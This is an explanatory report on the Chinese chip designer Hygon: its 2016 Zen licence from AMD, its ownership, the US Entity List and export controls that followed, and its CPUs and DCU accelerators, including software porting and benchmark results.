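# Hygon Information Technology: Chinese chipmaker and US export controls

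## The AMD licence that created Hygon's processors

Hygon Information Technology (海光信息) is a Chinese company that designs processors for servers and workstations. It began in Tianjin in 2014 as Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment, or THATIC, and has traded on the Shanghai Stock Exchange since August 2022. It sells central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer's operating system and programs, and AI chips that it calls deep computing units, or DCUs. In the summary of its 2025 annual report, Hygon (2026) lists telecoms, finance, internet companies, education and transport among the industries that use its CPUs. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 14.95 billion yuan, 58% more than a year earlier, according to Hygon's third-quarter report (2026).

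Unlike most Chinese rivals' CPUs, Hygon's use the x86 instruction set. An instruction set is the fixed group of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding numbers or fetching a value from memory. Software compiled for one instruction set won't run on a chip with another unless someone rebuilds or translates it. Intel and AMD processors also use x86, and most server software exists in x86 form, so a bank that replaces an Intel server with a Hygon one can, in principle, keep its programs.

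Very few companies may make x86 processors. Intel holds patents related to x86 and doesn't want newcomers, but AMD developed the 64-bit version used today, so each firm depends on the other's rights, as Cutress and Wilson (2020) explain in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, a review for the hardware site AnandTech. Taiwan's VIA Technologies now holds a third licence, which once belonged to Cyrix, according to Computing's *AMD denies 'inappropriately' sharing chip technology with the Chinese firm* (2019). A Chinese start-up that wanted to sell x86 processors therefore needed one of these companies as a partner.

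Like AMD, Hygon is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips, to make them. A server CPU has a few dozen powerful cores that can run any sort of program. An AI accelerator such as the DCU instead has a great many small arithmetic units that do the same calculation on different numbers at once, because training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations.

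### The 2016 deal

AMD badly needed money in the mid-2010s. Its previous generation of CPUs had done poorly against Intel's, its debts at one point exceeded its tangible assets, and it had sold its headquarters and leased the buildings back. Its promising new processor design, Zen, was not yet on sale. THATIC wanted x86 technology and had Chinese backers, chiefly Sugon (Dawning Information Industry), a maker of supercomputers and servers. In 2016 the two companies agreed that AMD would license Zen for chips to be sold in China.

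The partners set up two joint ventures in Chengdu and divided the work between them. American coverage often calls the design venture simply "Hygon", which has caused much confusion.

| | HMC | Design venture |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics | Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design |
| AMD's stake | 51% | 30% |
| Hygon's stake | 49% | 70% |
| Work | Held the licensed core design and ordered the silicon | Requested changes, packaged and sold the chips |
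| Share of the licence fees | $71 million | $309 million |
| Net profit in 2021 | 11.8 million yuan | 733.5 million yuan |

Cutress and Wilson traced how a chip moved between the two ventures. AMD licensed one core design to HMC, along with a suggested layout for the rest of the chip. HMC passed the floorplan, a map of where each block sits on the silicon, to the design venture. The design venture requested changes for Chinese customers, and AMD engineers working at HMC approved or rejected them. HMC then ordered the silicon from the foundry GlobalFoundries and sold it to the design venture, which packaged and sold it in China.

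The arrangement suited both sides. The Chinese partner's access to the core of the design went through AMD's engineers, in a company where AMD held the majority. The chips were sold by a company with 70% Chinese ownership, so the seller could call them Chinese, an important advantage with a government that favours domestic suppliers. The arrangement also didn't breach AMD's agreements with Intel, probably in part because the design stayed in a company with an AMD majority.

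AMD had less control over HMC than its 51% stake suggests. Hygon (2022) disclosed many of the deal's terms when it answered questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange before its listing. HMC is only a production centre and may sell its chips only to the design venture. Hygon supplied all of HMC's operating money. Three quarters of the directors had to approve budgets and results, and Hygon's accounts include both ventures as subsidiaries. Cutress and Wilson also put AMD's stake in THATIC at 51% or more, which can't have been true by 2022, because just before the listing Sugon, Chengdu's state investors and two partnerships together held 71% of the parent company.

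Sources disagree on how much AMD earned. Feldman (2018), in *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs*, gives the usual figure of $293 million in cash plus a royalty on each chip sold. The fees in Hygon's reply total $380 million, but they also cover graphics-processor technology, which probably explains the difference. Cutress and Wilson estimate that AMD had collected about $200 million by mid-2019, while Business Insider India, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports nearly $300 million in licensing fees, in addition to royalties.

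Besides fees and royalties, AMD was entitled to its share of the ventures' profits. Both ventures lost money in 2019, but in 2021 AMD's share came to about 226 million yuan, nearly all from the design venture. By the end of that year, neither venture had paid out any profit.

Hygon also licenses the intellectual property it derives from AMD's technology back to AMD under a cross-licence. Hygon told the exchange that AMD was very unlikely to use it because the two companies' designs had already diverged.

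AMD licensed only the first generation of Zen. Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had confirmed at the Computex trade show in 2019 that no further designs would follow. A few weeks later, on 24 June, the US Commerce Department put THATIC on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive items under American export rules. When it went public, Hygon (2022) told investors that AMD had stopped its technical services, but that nothing had yet prevented Hygon from using the technology it already held.

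### The Dhyana processor

Hygon sent samples of its first processor to a customer in August 2017 and made its first sale in May 2018. Early reports treated the chip, known in the West as Dhyana, as a copy of EPYC, AMD's server processor. Feldman wrote that it was said to be essentially identical to EPYC apart from the vendor ID and family number, which software uses to recognise a chip. Supporting it took fewer than 200 new lines of code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft certified the chip for Windows Server 2019 in October 2018, and Red Hat and SUSE certified it for their versions of Linux in March 2019. That sort of support normally takes years for a chip with a new instruction set.

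Cutress and Wilson were the first in the West to test Dhyana publicly. They obtained the chips only because an American subsidiary of Hygon or Sugon, which had been testing them, closed after the Entity List decision and sold its engineering samples. They tested a desktop-style system with one eight-core chip and a Sugon server with two 32-core chips. They measured the caches and memory, timed individual instructions, and ran ordinary Windows benchmarks.

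The core layout and cache sizes matched the first Zen exactly, and performance on integers (whole numbers) was nearly the same. Floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large or small numbers and makes up most scientific computing, was slower. Many simple instructions ran at half AMD's rate. Additions and subtractions, for instance, fell from two per clock cycle to one. Division and square root were no longer pipelined, so the chip could not start one such operation before finishing the last. AVX and AVX2, instructions that process several numbers at a time, appeared as supported but didn't work, which Cutress and Wilson attributed to a firmware bug.

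Hygon also changed the cryptography. EPYC can encrypt the memory of virtual machines with widely used Western methods such as RSA, SHA and AES, which Dhyana replaces with the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4. Dhyana's cores also lacked AMD's hardware support for AES, so the AES benchmark score was much lower. On the server chip, the instruction that produces a seed for random numbers took at least 12,000 clock cycles, compared with 1,200 on a desktop Zen chip, but the instruction that generates the numbers was faster than AMD's. Cutress and Wilson inferred that the random numbers were of lower quality, but this was a guess based only on speed, and they found the same slow seeding on some of AMD's own chips.

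In the Windows benchmarks, the eight-core Dhyana scored between AMD's six-core and eight-core desktop processors of the same generation. The 64-core server often lost to a single eight-core AMD desktop chip. That result is weak evidence compared with the instruction timings, because the testers could use only half of the server's memory channels and the diagnostic software they tried identified every core as a separate processor.

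Some instructions run more slowly on Hygon's processors than on AMD's, so they aren't simply rebadged AMD chips. Cutress and Wilson think the slowdown was deliberate. American export rules rated processors partly by how many floating-point operations they could do per second, so cutting that rate would have made the design easier to export. This explanation is plausible, but AMD would not list the changes or say who had asked for them.

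### The dispute over the deal

On 27 June 2019, days after the Entity List decision, the Wall Street Journal published *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'*, an investigation by O'Keeffe and Spegele (2019). They reported that the deal had helped revive AMD and had alarmed national-security officials, who wanted to hold back China's supercomputers. According to Business Insider India's summary of the story, the Pentagon had tried to stop AMD from forming the partnership. Current and former officials also told the Journal they believed AMD had built two interlocking ventures to sidestep American rules, including those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led body that reviews foreign investment in American businesses.

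The officials had some reason to worry about where the chips would end up. The ventures' American managers assured staff that Dhyana was for commercial customers such as Baidu and Tencent, but Sugon told Chinese state media that x86 technology could serve China's effort to build the world's first exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations per second. The Journal reported both statements, according to CDRinfo.

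AMD answered the same day in a statement that Tom's Hardware published in *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* (2019). The company said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments and other agencies from 2015 onwards, before it formed the ventures, and that none had objected. AMD also said Commerce had told it that the technology was "not restricted or otherwise prohibited from being transferred". Fortune (2019) reported this as approval, which is slightly stronger than AMD's wording.

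The claim of "no objections" is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's attempt to stop the deal. Engadget's *AMD denies improperly sharing CPU tech with China* (2019) presented both versions, including the Journal's sources, who said that Defense and Commerce had both raised concerns. The two versions may both be accurate if the design fell below the export thresholds, because officials could then dislike the deal intensely and still have no formal ground to block it. AMD seems to have the better case on legality, since the officials complained that the deal went around the rules, which is different from breaking them.

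AMD's defence looks weaker on the separate question of whether it gave away too much. AMD said that the technology was slower than other processors on the market, and that the company had not handed over the register transfer level (RTL), the detailed description of a chip's logic that serves as its source code. According to the Journal, AMD also left out American encryption technology. These limits on what Hygon received in 2016 were real, but they are weak evidence of how much its engineers could learn.

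Hygon's own account to the stock exchange is the best evidence on that point. Hygon wrote that in developing its first processor it had used AMD's technology to go through the entire design process for a high-end CPU, from architecture and circuits to microcode and testing. It also said it had replaced some of the licensed blocks, modified source code and developed its own security module. This need not contradict AMD on the RTL, because the changes to source code may have taken place inside HMC, under AMD's engineers. Hygon also had a strong reason to sound self-sufficient, as the exchange was asking whether it could manage without AMD. Even allowing for that, Hygon appears to have learned a lot about designing processors through the deal.

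The performance limit didn't last long either. Hygon's second-generation 7285, released in early 2020, scored 348 on a standard integer test in a two-processor server. Six Intel Platinum server chips from the same year scored between 344 and 392, so the fastest scored about 13% higher than the 7285. The comparison is rough because Hygon chose the Intel chips itself and halved Intel's published four-processor scores to get comparable numbers.

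### Who owns Hygon

AMD owns parts of the two ventures, but the largest shareholders of Hygon, the parent company, are Chinese. At the end of September 2026, Sugon held 27.96% of Hygon. Three investment companies owned by the city of Chengdu held 7.21%, 5.92% and 3.87%, a total of 17%. Two partnerships held 10.81% and 5.59%, the second on behalf of employees.

Hygon classes Sugon as a "non-state" shareholder, but Sugon's controlling shareholder in 2022 was an asset-management company wholly owned by the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy answers directly to China's State Council, and its Communist Party group and personnel department choose the institute's director. If Sugon is counted as state-linked for these reasons, state and state-linked shareholders together hold about 45% of Hygon.

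When Hygon listed, it officially said that nobody controlled it. Its main shareholders promised not to seek control for three years, until August 2025. To show that Sugon and the academy's own holding company acted separately, Hygon cited a January 2021 vote on a new director, in which Sugon voted in favour and the holding company abstained. It was the only shareholder vote between 2019 and 2021 on which the voting shareholders had differed. Many people in the company had also come from Sugon. A former Sugon director controlled the larger partnership, and all four members of the committee running the employees' partnership had worked at Sugon.

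Public bodies therefore have enough votes to influence Hygon's major decisions, and an outside buyer could not easily bypass their stake. The shareholdings don't show that anyone in government chooses its products or customers. Hygon's *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) says that "Party-building" guides its compliance work, but this doesn't show it either, since such language is common in Chinese corporate reports.

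Hygon and Sugon planned to merge in 2025, which would have changed the balance among the state-linked owners. The merger would have eliminated Sugon's block of shares and made the Chengdu companies the largest shareholder without their buying any shares, as Chengdu Industry Investment Group (2025) disclosed in June. Hygon and Sugon called off the merger in December.

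## The 2019 Entity List decision and later restrictions

In June 2019 the United States added Hygon to the Entity List. The main reason it gave was that Hygon's largest shareholder, Sugon, built supercomputers and had military customers. American officials did not accuse Hygon itself of any particular wrongdoing.

### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, maintains the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. A majority can add a company, but only a unanimous vote can remove one or change its entry, according to the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the official notice of the Hygon decision. One department can therefore keep a company on the list indefinitely. The committee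 can add a company without proof of an offence if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

Suppliers then need a licence to send the company goods, software or technology. For Hygon, the requirement covers every item subject to the American export rules, including ordinary ones. Those rules apply to anything shipped from the United States, to American-made items anywhere, and to foreign-made items with enough controlled American content. They bind suppliers in any country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *United States Continues to Tighten Restrictions on Chinese Tech Companies*. Officials judge applications to supply Hygon under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant persuades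 them otherwise.

The Entity List controls what suppliers send to Hygon. Customers may still buy Hygon's chips, and investors may buy its shares. Hygon went public in August 2022, selling 300 million new shares at 36 yuan each and raising 10.8 billion yuan before costs. Its listing announcement shows that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, bought about 600 million yuan of the shares. The list does not cancel a technology licence that a company already holds or require it to return design files.

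### The decision of June 2019

The Commerce Department announced the decision on Friday 21 June, as Bloomberg News reported in *U.S. adds Chinese technology companies to export blacklist* (2019), and it took effect the following Monday. It added five entities: Hygon, HMC, the design venture, Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The names are confusing because the parent company appears as "Higon", with THATIC among its five aliases, while "Hygon" appears as an alias of the design venture. This makes little legal difference, since the parent, HMC and the design venture are all on the list.

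The Bureau based its case on supercomputers, naming Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the National University of Defense Technology as the three bodies leading China's development of exascale machines. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers. A research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. The university had been on the list since 2015 for using American processors in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. It had since bought parts using another name and four other addresses, so the committee added the name and addresses to its entry.

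The committee determined that Sugon and the Wuxi institute "are involved" in activities contrary to American interests, but that Hygon and its two ventures only posed a significant risk of involvement. It considered them a risk because Sugon owned Hygon, and Hygon owned parts of the ventures.

The Bureau wrongly called Sugon the majority owner of Hygon. Hygon's shareholder record shows that Sugon held 36.44% in June 2019 and Chengdu's state investors held 25.52%. I can see the concern even without a majority stake, and the committee only had to find a significant risk. Sugon was still the largest shareholder, and related parties, including Sugon, accounted for 87% of Hygon's sales that year.

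### What AMD had already stopped

AMD had ruled out further technology transfers before the listing. On 4 June, Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019) reported Lisa Su's remarks from Computex. *All Ryzen* (Cutress, 2019) is the fullest record. AnandTech published this transcript after the listing, but the conversation took place before it. A reporter asked whether the venture would go on to Zen 2 and Zen 3, AMD's next two designs. Su replied that AMD was not discussing any more technology transfers. Asked whether she meant that AMD was not discussing them with the Chinese partner or with the press, she said the deal was a "single generation technology license" and that there were no others.

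If Su described AMD's contract correctly, it had never included Zen 2, so the listing did not take Zen 2 away from Hygon. She didn't tell Tom's Hardware whether the trade war had influenced AMD's decision not to go beyond the original licence. AMD might have sold Hygon a second licence if trade tensions had been lower.

The listing ended the help that AMD was still giving Hygon. At Computex, Su had said that AMD was continuing the joint venture. According to a statement published by Tom's Hardware, by 27 June AMD had restricted its sales and purchases and taken steps to prevent transfers to the listed companies. Hygon later confirmed that AMD's technical services had stopped. Su had also said that there was not much work on AMD's side, which would make the loss fairly small, though she had an obvious reason to play down AMD's role. The more lasting effect was that AMD could no longer change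 its mind about newer designs without a US government licence, which it would almost certainly have been refused.

Hygon kept the first-generation Zen technology and whatever it had built on it. The exact scope of the licence is unclear. When Cutress asked Su whether the licence covered a core or x86 in general, she answered only, "A single implementation."

AMD also continued to expect money from the deal. Licence fees fell due as the ventures reached certain milestones, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2019) for the quarter of the listing. AMD's annual report filed in 2020 still mentioned royalties it expected from the ventures' future products. AMD booked income from this licence as "licensing gain", and AMD (2022) reported $83 million under that heading for the first quarter of 2022, up from $4 million a year earlier. Most of that probably came from the Chinese ventures, in which case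 they were still reaching milestones or paying substantial royalties almost three years after the listing. Tom's Hardware's 2019 claim that the order "effectively shuts down the joint venture" turned out to be wrong.

### The rules that followed

The 2019 listing stopped factories in the United States from making chips for Hygon, but factories in Taiwan or South Korea could generally still do so, even using American machines.

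The Commerce Department closed that gap on 7 October 2022, eight weeks after Hygon's shares began trading. It used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The department applied a strict version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including Hygon, both of its ventures and Sugon, and marked their entries with a "footnote 4". If a foreign supplier's product depends on American technology in one of the specified ways, the supplier now needs a licence when Hygon is the buyer, the user or another party to the deal, or when the product will go into something Hygon makes or orders. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, this cut Hygon's legal access to foreign manufacturing.

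The October 2022 package also included rules that applied to all of China. One restricted the most powerful AI chips, including those that foreign foundries make for Chinese designers. Another restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers, which the department defined as machines capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet. The AI-chip rule mainly affects Hygon's DCUs. The supercomputer rule can also apply to its CPUs, because a foundry needs a licence to supply otherwise unrestricted chips if it knows they will go into such a machine.

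In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI accelerator and feeds it data quickly. The control covered HBM above a set bandwidth per unit of area, a threshold that all HBM then in production exceeded, and it applied to foreign-made stacks too. It affects Hygon's DCU line but not its CPUs, which use ordinary memory modules.

The January 2025 rule covered foundries and the companies that package chips. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip, broadly one made at the 16/14-nanometre level or below, is a restricted AI chip. The customer can overcome the presumption if it is an approved designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has few enough transistors. The department was responding to the discovery that chips Taiwan's TSMC had made for another Chinese designer had ended up in a Huawei accelerator.

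Hygon already needed a licence to buy foreign-made chips and memory in its own name, so the 2024 and 2025 rules matter to it mostly because they make it harder to buy through someone else. Before those rules, a Chinese distributor not on the Entity List might have bought HBM legally, and a little-known design firm might have placed an order with a foreign foundry. This is an inference from how the rules fit together, and it doesn't mean Hygon used either route.

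In September 2025 the department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed entities. It suspended this rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Hygon, HMC and the design venture need licences whether or not the rule is in force, because they are on the list by name. The rule would matter for Hygon's other majority-owned subsidiaries. A Sugon stake of about 28%, the size of its stake in Hygon, wouldn't on its own bring a company under the rule.

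### Who makes the chips

Public information about who manufactured Hygon's processors is scarce after the first one, Dhyana. Cutress and Wilson established that HMC ordered Dhyana from GlobalFoundries, and Wccftech's *AMD THATIC Hit With U.S. Blacklist, No More Zen Cores For China* described the ventures' chips as 14-nanometre products. GlobalFoundries made its 14-nanometre chips in New York State, so from 24 June 2019 it would have needed an American licence to ship them to Hygon.

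Hygon acknowledged in 2022 that the listing had affected its purchases of design software and ready-made circuit blocks, as well as its tape-outs, when finished chip designs are sent to a foundry. Some design software suppliers had not renewed their contracts, and Hygon warned that switching to others would cost money. It did not name its foundries.

Hygon must have had a supply of chips after it was added to the Entity List, because its revenue rose from 379 million yuan in 2019 to 2.31 billion in 2021. Chips bought before the listing could explain part of that increase. But a sixfold rise, with a new processor and the first DCU on sale, suggests that production also continued. Until October 2022, a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea could have supplied Hygon without necessarily breaking American rules.

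After that date the most likely manufacturer is SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. This too is an inference, based on which foundries remain available to Hygon. SMIC also uses American equipment, so it would formally need a licence to supply Hygon, but American officials have much less leverage over a Chinese foundry than over TSMC or Samsung. If SMIC does make Hygon's chips, Hygon now competes with Huawei and other Chinese designers for the same limited production lines.

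### The processors after Dhyana

Hygon has kept releasing processors without AMD's help. The second generation came out in early 2020, too soon after the Entity List decision to show much about what Hygon could do alone, because server chips usually take years to develop. When Hygon listed on the stock market, it was selling two generations of CPU and developing others, and it told investors that it had done the later development itself. A third generation went on sale in 2022. The fourth, the C86-4G series, was current in June 2026, when Hygon presented a 128-core successor.

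*Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026), an article on the hardware site Wccftech, describes the new chip. Each of its 128 cores can run four threads, or streams of instructions, at once, for a total of 512. Hygon says that the new core does at least 15% more work per clock cycle and that the chip will compete with Intel's Xeon 6. The company also advertises 10 trillion double-precision calculations per second, 104 PCIe 5.0 connections for accelerators and other devices, and new instructions for AI arithmetic. A server with two of the chips would have 256 cores and 1,024 threads.

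All these figures come from Hygon. The calculation speed is a theoretical peak. At about 2.4 gigahertz, a believable clock speed for a chip of this size, 128 cores doing 32 operations per cycle would reach 10 trillion operations a second, but that peak is a poor guide to how the chip would run a database. No test is named for the 15% improvement. It is also unclear whether customers can buy the chip, because Hygon's promotional image describes it as mass-produced while Mujtaba writes of plans and continuing development.

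The new chip's features are more informative than its speeds. It has four threads per core, up from two in the first Zen, and adds support for AVX-512, a set of instructions for processing many numbers at once. If Hygon's description is accurate, its engineers have changed the core far beyond what AMD licensed in 2016. The feature list doesn't show how well the core works, and it deserves some caution until outsiders have tested the hardware, because some of Dhyana's listed instructions didn't work.

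Intel launched a 128-core Xeon 6 in September 2024, so Hygon's announcement came a little under two years behind on core count alone. The performance gap could be much larger or somewhat smaller, depending on clock speed, power use and the manufacturing process, and only independent tests would show which.

### Whether the listing came too late

The argument that the Entity List decision came too late is that by June 2019 Hygon had been selling Dhyana for a year, and its engineers already knew how to take a server processor from design to sale. An export rule can stop further transfers of technology, but it can't remove the knowledge engineers have already gained.

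AMD's defence at the time was that it had put protections in place to stop anyone from misusing or reverse engineering its technology "to develop future generations of processors". Those protections did not prevent Hygon from releasing several generations of processors based on that technology. Hygon may have done so within the licence, which plainly allowed for derived technology, since Hygon licenses that technology back to AMD.

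Processor designs age quickly, and the listing left Hygon with an old one. Su told journalists at Computex that Zen 3 was far along in development and that work on Zen 4 had begun. AMD has claimed gains in work per clock cycle of roughly 15%, 19%, 13% and 16% for the four generations after the first Zen, which compound to nearly 80%. Meanwhile, Hygon had to find its own improvements. Sugon also planned an exascale supercomputer based on Zen 2, according to Tom's Hardware, but the listing barred AMD from supplying chips for it without a licence.

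I find the first argument stronger where design knowledge is concerned.

Hygon already had the knowledge AMD had shared by the time of the 2019 listing, and AMD's contract, as Su described it, would have kept Zen 2 from Hygon even without US restrictions. The listing made it very hard for AMD to change that, and it cut Hygon off from AMD's engineers and an American foundry. The October 2022 rule probably hurt Hygon more than the listing did, because Hygon can design a new core by itself but cannot manufacture one.

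The policy could backfire, as an earlier restriction may have done. In 2015, the Obama administration blocked sales of some Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers, and Tom's Hardware noted that many people credit that decision with pushing China to develop its own chips for the Tianhe machines. Hygon started from a better position than the Tianhe engineers because it already had a licensed design and several years' practice when the US restricted it.

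## Hygon's AI accelerators: design, software and tests

Hygon's other product line is the DCU, an accelerator card that works alongside a server's CPU. When a program reaches a heavy calculation, the CPU copies the data into the card's memory and starts a short program called a kernel on the card. Thousands of threads then run the kernel at once, each on its own piece of the data.

Hygon's DCU, or "Deep-learning Computing Unit" in the company's 2025 annual report, isn't only for AI. It is a GPGPU, a graphics processor that does general calculations. Huawei's Ascend chips centre on the few operations that neural networks use most. In August 2025 Yang Chao of Hygon told physicists in Changchun that general-purpose chips were the only kind that developers widely used to create new AI algorithms. Yang was promoting Hygon's approach, but the argument has some force because programmers can write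 a kernel for almost any new operation on a GPGPU, while a specialised chip may be slow at operations its designers didn't expect.

The DCU also handles 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant decimal digits. Simulations of weather or plasma often need that precision because they repeat the same update thousands of times, and rounding errors carry over from each step to the next. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, but it takes a quarter of the memory, and a chip can usually do many more 16-bit calculations per second.

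Huawei's Ascend 910A has no matrix units even for 32-bit numbers, so *SGEMM-cube* (2025) describes how to approximate 32-bit results with 16-bit hardware. The later Ascend 910 is also designed mainly for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

A supercomputing centre can run both physics and AI on the same DCUs. Yang listed an ocean model that ran on more than 26,200 of them and a simulation of the universe that used more than 24,000. But 64-bit circuits take up chip area that a pure AI design could give to 16-bit ones. This is a significant drawback for Hygon because its access to advanced manufacturing is limited.

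### Generations and specifications

Hygon began designing its first DCU, Shensuan-1, in 2018, according to brokerage analyst Fang's *海光信息（688041）* (2025). Hygon was selling it in quantity by 2021 and cited those sales as one reason for its first annual profit. Another brokerage report, *国产 CPU+DCU龙头，AI算力国产化势不可逆* (2024), listed two DCU generations on sale in May 2024 and a third in development. By December 2025 the third was on sale and Hygon was working on a fourth. The 2024 report also gives an analyst's estimate, not a test result, that Shensuan-1 would reach at least 40% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020.

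Hygon's cards have different names from its chip generations. Chen, Mi and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to the K100 AI. Their paper, *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*, describes the BW1000 as the newer card. Judging by the dates, the BW1000 is probably third-generation. The arithmetic rates below are theoretical peaks in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second).

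| Card | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit rate | 64-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K100 | 32 GB HBM2 | Unknown | 24.5 | Unknown |
| K100 AI | 64 GB, HBM2 or HBM3 | 896 or 1,200 GB/s | 192 or 196 | Unknown |
| BW1000 | 64 GB HBM2e | 1,800 GB/s | Unknown | 30 |
| Tianxi series | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The K100 figures come from *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on measuring computing capacity. The JuZhou Team, which trained an image generator on K100 AI cards, reports slightly different figures for them in *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). The BW1000 figures come from *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of a plasma simulation.

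The K100 AI has about eight times the 16-bit rate of the K100, and the two are easy to confuse. The JuZhou Team uses both names for its cards, but the specifications show that they are the AI version.

The DCUs trail their competitors most clearly in memory. Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 for China, has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s, and an Ascend 910 has 128 GB with 3,200 GB/s, according to *SMC-AI* (2026). US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) make it harder for Hygon to catch up.

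### Moving a CUDA program to a DCU

Programmers write most accelerator software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface. Hygon supports HIP, AMD's close equivalent, so a team with a CUDA program first has to translate it into HIP. The two organise threads in much the same way, and many commands differ only in name. For instance, the command that reserves memory on the card is cudaMalloc in CUDA and hipMalloc in HIP. Conversion tools can make many of these substitutions automatically.

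The team then compiles the program with DTK, Hygon's toolkit, whose compiler turns HIP code into machine code for the DCU. CUDA programs also rely on Nvidia's libraries for common jobs such as multiplying matrices or passing data between cards. The team must replace these libraries with DTK's equivalents and write its own code for anything missing. It then checks the results against the original program's and tunes the kernels for the new hardware.

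This route saves a team from redesigning its algorithms, but the team may still have to rewrite the most demanding code. Fan and colleagues moved FBPIC, a plasma simulation written in Python, to the BW1000. The original used Numba, which turns Python into CUDA code. Numba's developers had stopped maintaining its support for AMD's software, so Fan and colleagues rewrote the main kernels in C and C++, using only features that both CUDA and HIP accept. Physicists can keep using the original Python interface, and the new kernels run on both Nvidia and Hygon cards.

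A DCU runs threads in groups of 64, and programmers must choose how many threads to put in each block of work. Across 11 kernels, the worst choice took between 1.01 and 3.49 times as long as the best. Tuning this choice cut the time for one step of a large simulation from 149 to 113 milliseconds. Sorting only an index of the particles took about as long as moving all their data, because it added other work.

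A program that has only run on CPUs takes more work to convert. Yang described how developers converted AVAS, which simulates a heavy-ion accelerator in Lanzhou. They reorganised its data, turned its parallel functions into kernels, rewrote algorithms to use the DCU's libraries and replaced the Windows compilers. In a test with 20,000 particles, one DCU was about 22 times as fast as 32 CPU cores on the longest run, but only 1.2 times as fast on the shortest.

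Hygon presents AI models as an easier case. Laoyaoba, a Chinese trade news site, reported the company's claim that DeepSeek's models run directly on DCUs without much adaptation, leaving engineers mainly to check accuracy and improve speed. The JuZhou Team had more trouble with the K100 AI, on which some operators, the basic calculations from which a neural network is built, gave slightly wrong results. Others couldn't do the backward calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust the model. The team fixed both problems with help from Sugon's engineers. Both accounts could be accurate, since running a finished model needs only the forward calculation.

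### What the DCU owes to AMD

Hygon's list of licence fees shows that AMD licensed graphics technology to its Chinese partners. It is less clear which AMD graphics design Hygon received, or how much of it remains in a DCU.

Other documents add little. In its listing notice, Hygon refers only to AMD's "high-end processor" technology, a term it uses for both CPUs and DCUs. In *国产 CPU 领军，受益于行业信创加速，成长空间广阔*, the brokerage analysts Miao and Zhang (2022) wrote that Hygon had developed its products, including the DCU, independently on the basis of early AMD technology, but they didn't identify any particular part of the DCU as AMD's.

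The software connection to AMD is much clearer. DTK uses HIP, and the JuZhou Team describe the K100 AI's software as compatible with ROCm, AMD's accelerator toolkit. Chen and colleagues also mention a hardware target called GFX928, which resembles the names AMD's compilers use for AMD's own graphics chips. But AMD publishes HIP and ROCm as open-source software, so another company could design a chip to work with them without copying AMD's hardware. The similarities are therefore weak evidence about the chip's hardware design.

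If Fang's date of 2018 is right, Hygon began the first DCU about a year before the Entity List decision, while AMD was still providing technical services. AMD's engineers could have helped with it, but none of these documents shows that they did.

### A plasma simulation on the BW1000

FBPIC simulates a laser pulse driving a wave through plasma, which can accelerate electrons to high energies. In a September 2026 study, Fan and colleagues timed the original program on an Nvidia V100, a card launched in 2017, and ran their rewritten version on the same V100 and on one BW1000. The BW1000 had 64 GB of HBM2e memory, ran DTK 25.04 and was part of the Sugon 8000 supercomputing system.

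| Grid size | Original program, V100 | Rewritten program, V100 | Rewritten program, BW1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,452 × 512 | 216 ms | 164 ms | 112 ms |
| 1,226 × 512 | 157 ms | 109 ms | 90 ms |
| 1,226 × 256 | 80 ms | 52 ms | 50 ms |

The study's main reported speed-up, 1.32 to 1.54 times, comes from comparing the two programs on the V100, so it measures the benefit of the rewriting, not of Hygon's hardware. With the rewritten program on both cards, the BW1000 was 46% faster than the V100 on the largest grid and only 4% faster on the smallest. That is a modest lead for a card with over four times the V100's peak 64-bit rate and twice its memory bandwidth. The smaller grids may have been too small to use the BW1000 fully.

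The BW1000's results passed the same checks against a known solution as the original program's, and the electric fields that Fan and colleagues compared differed from the original's by at most about 0.05%.

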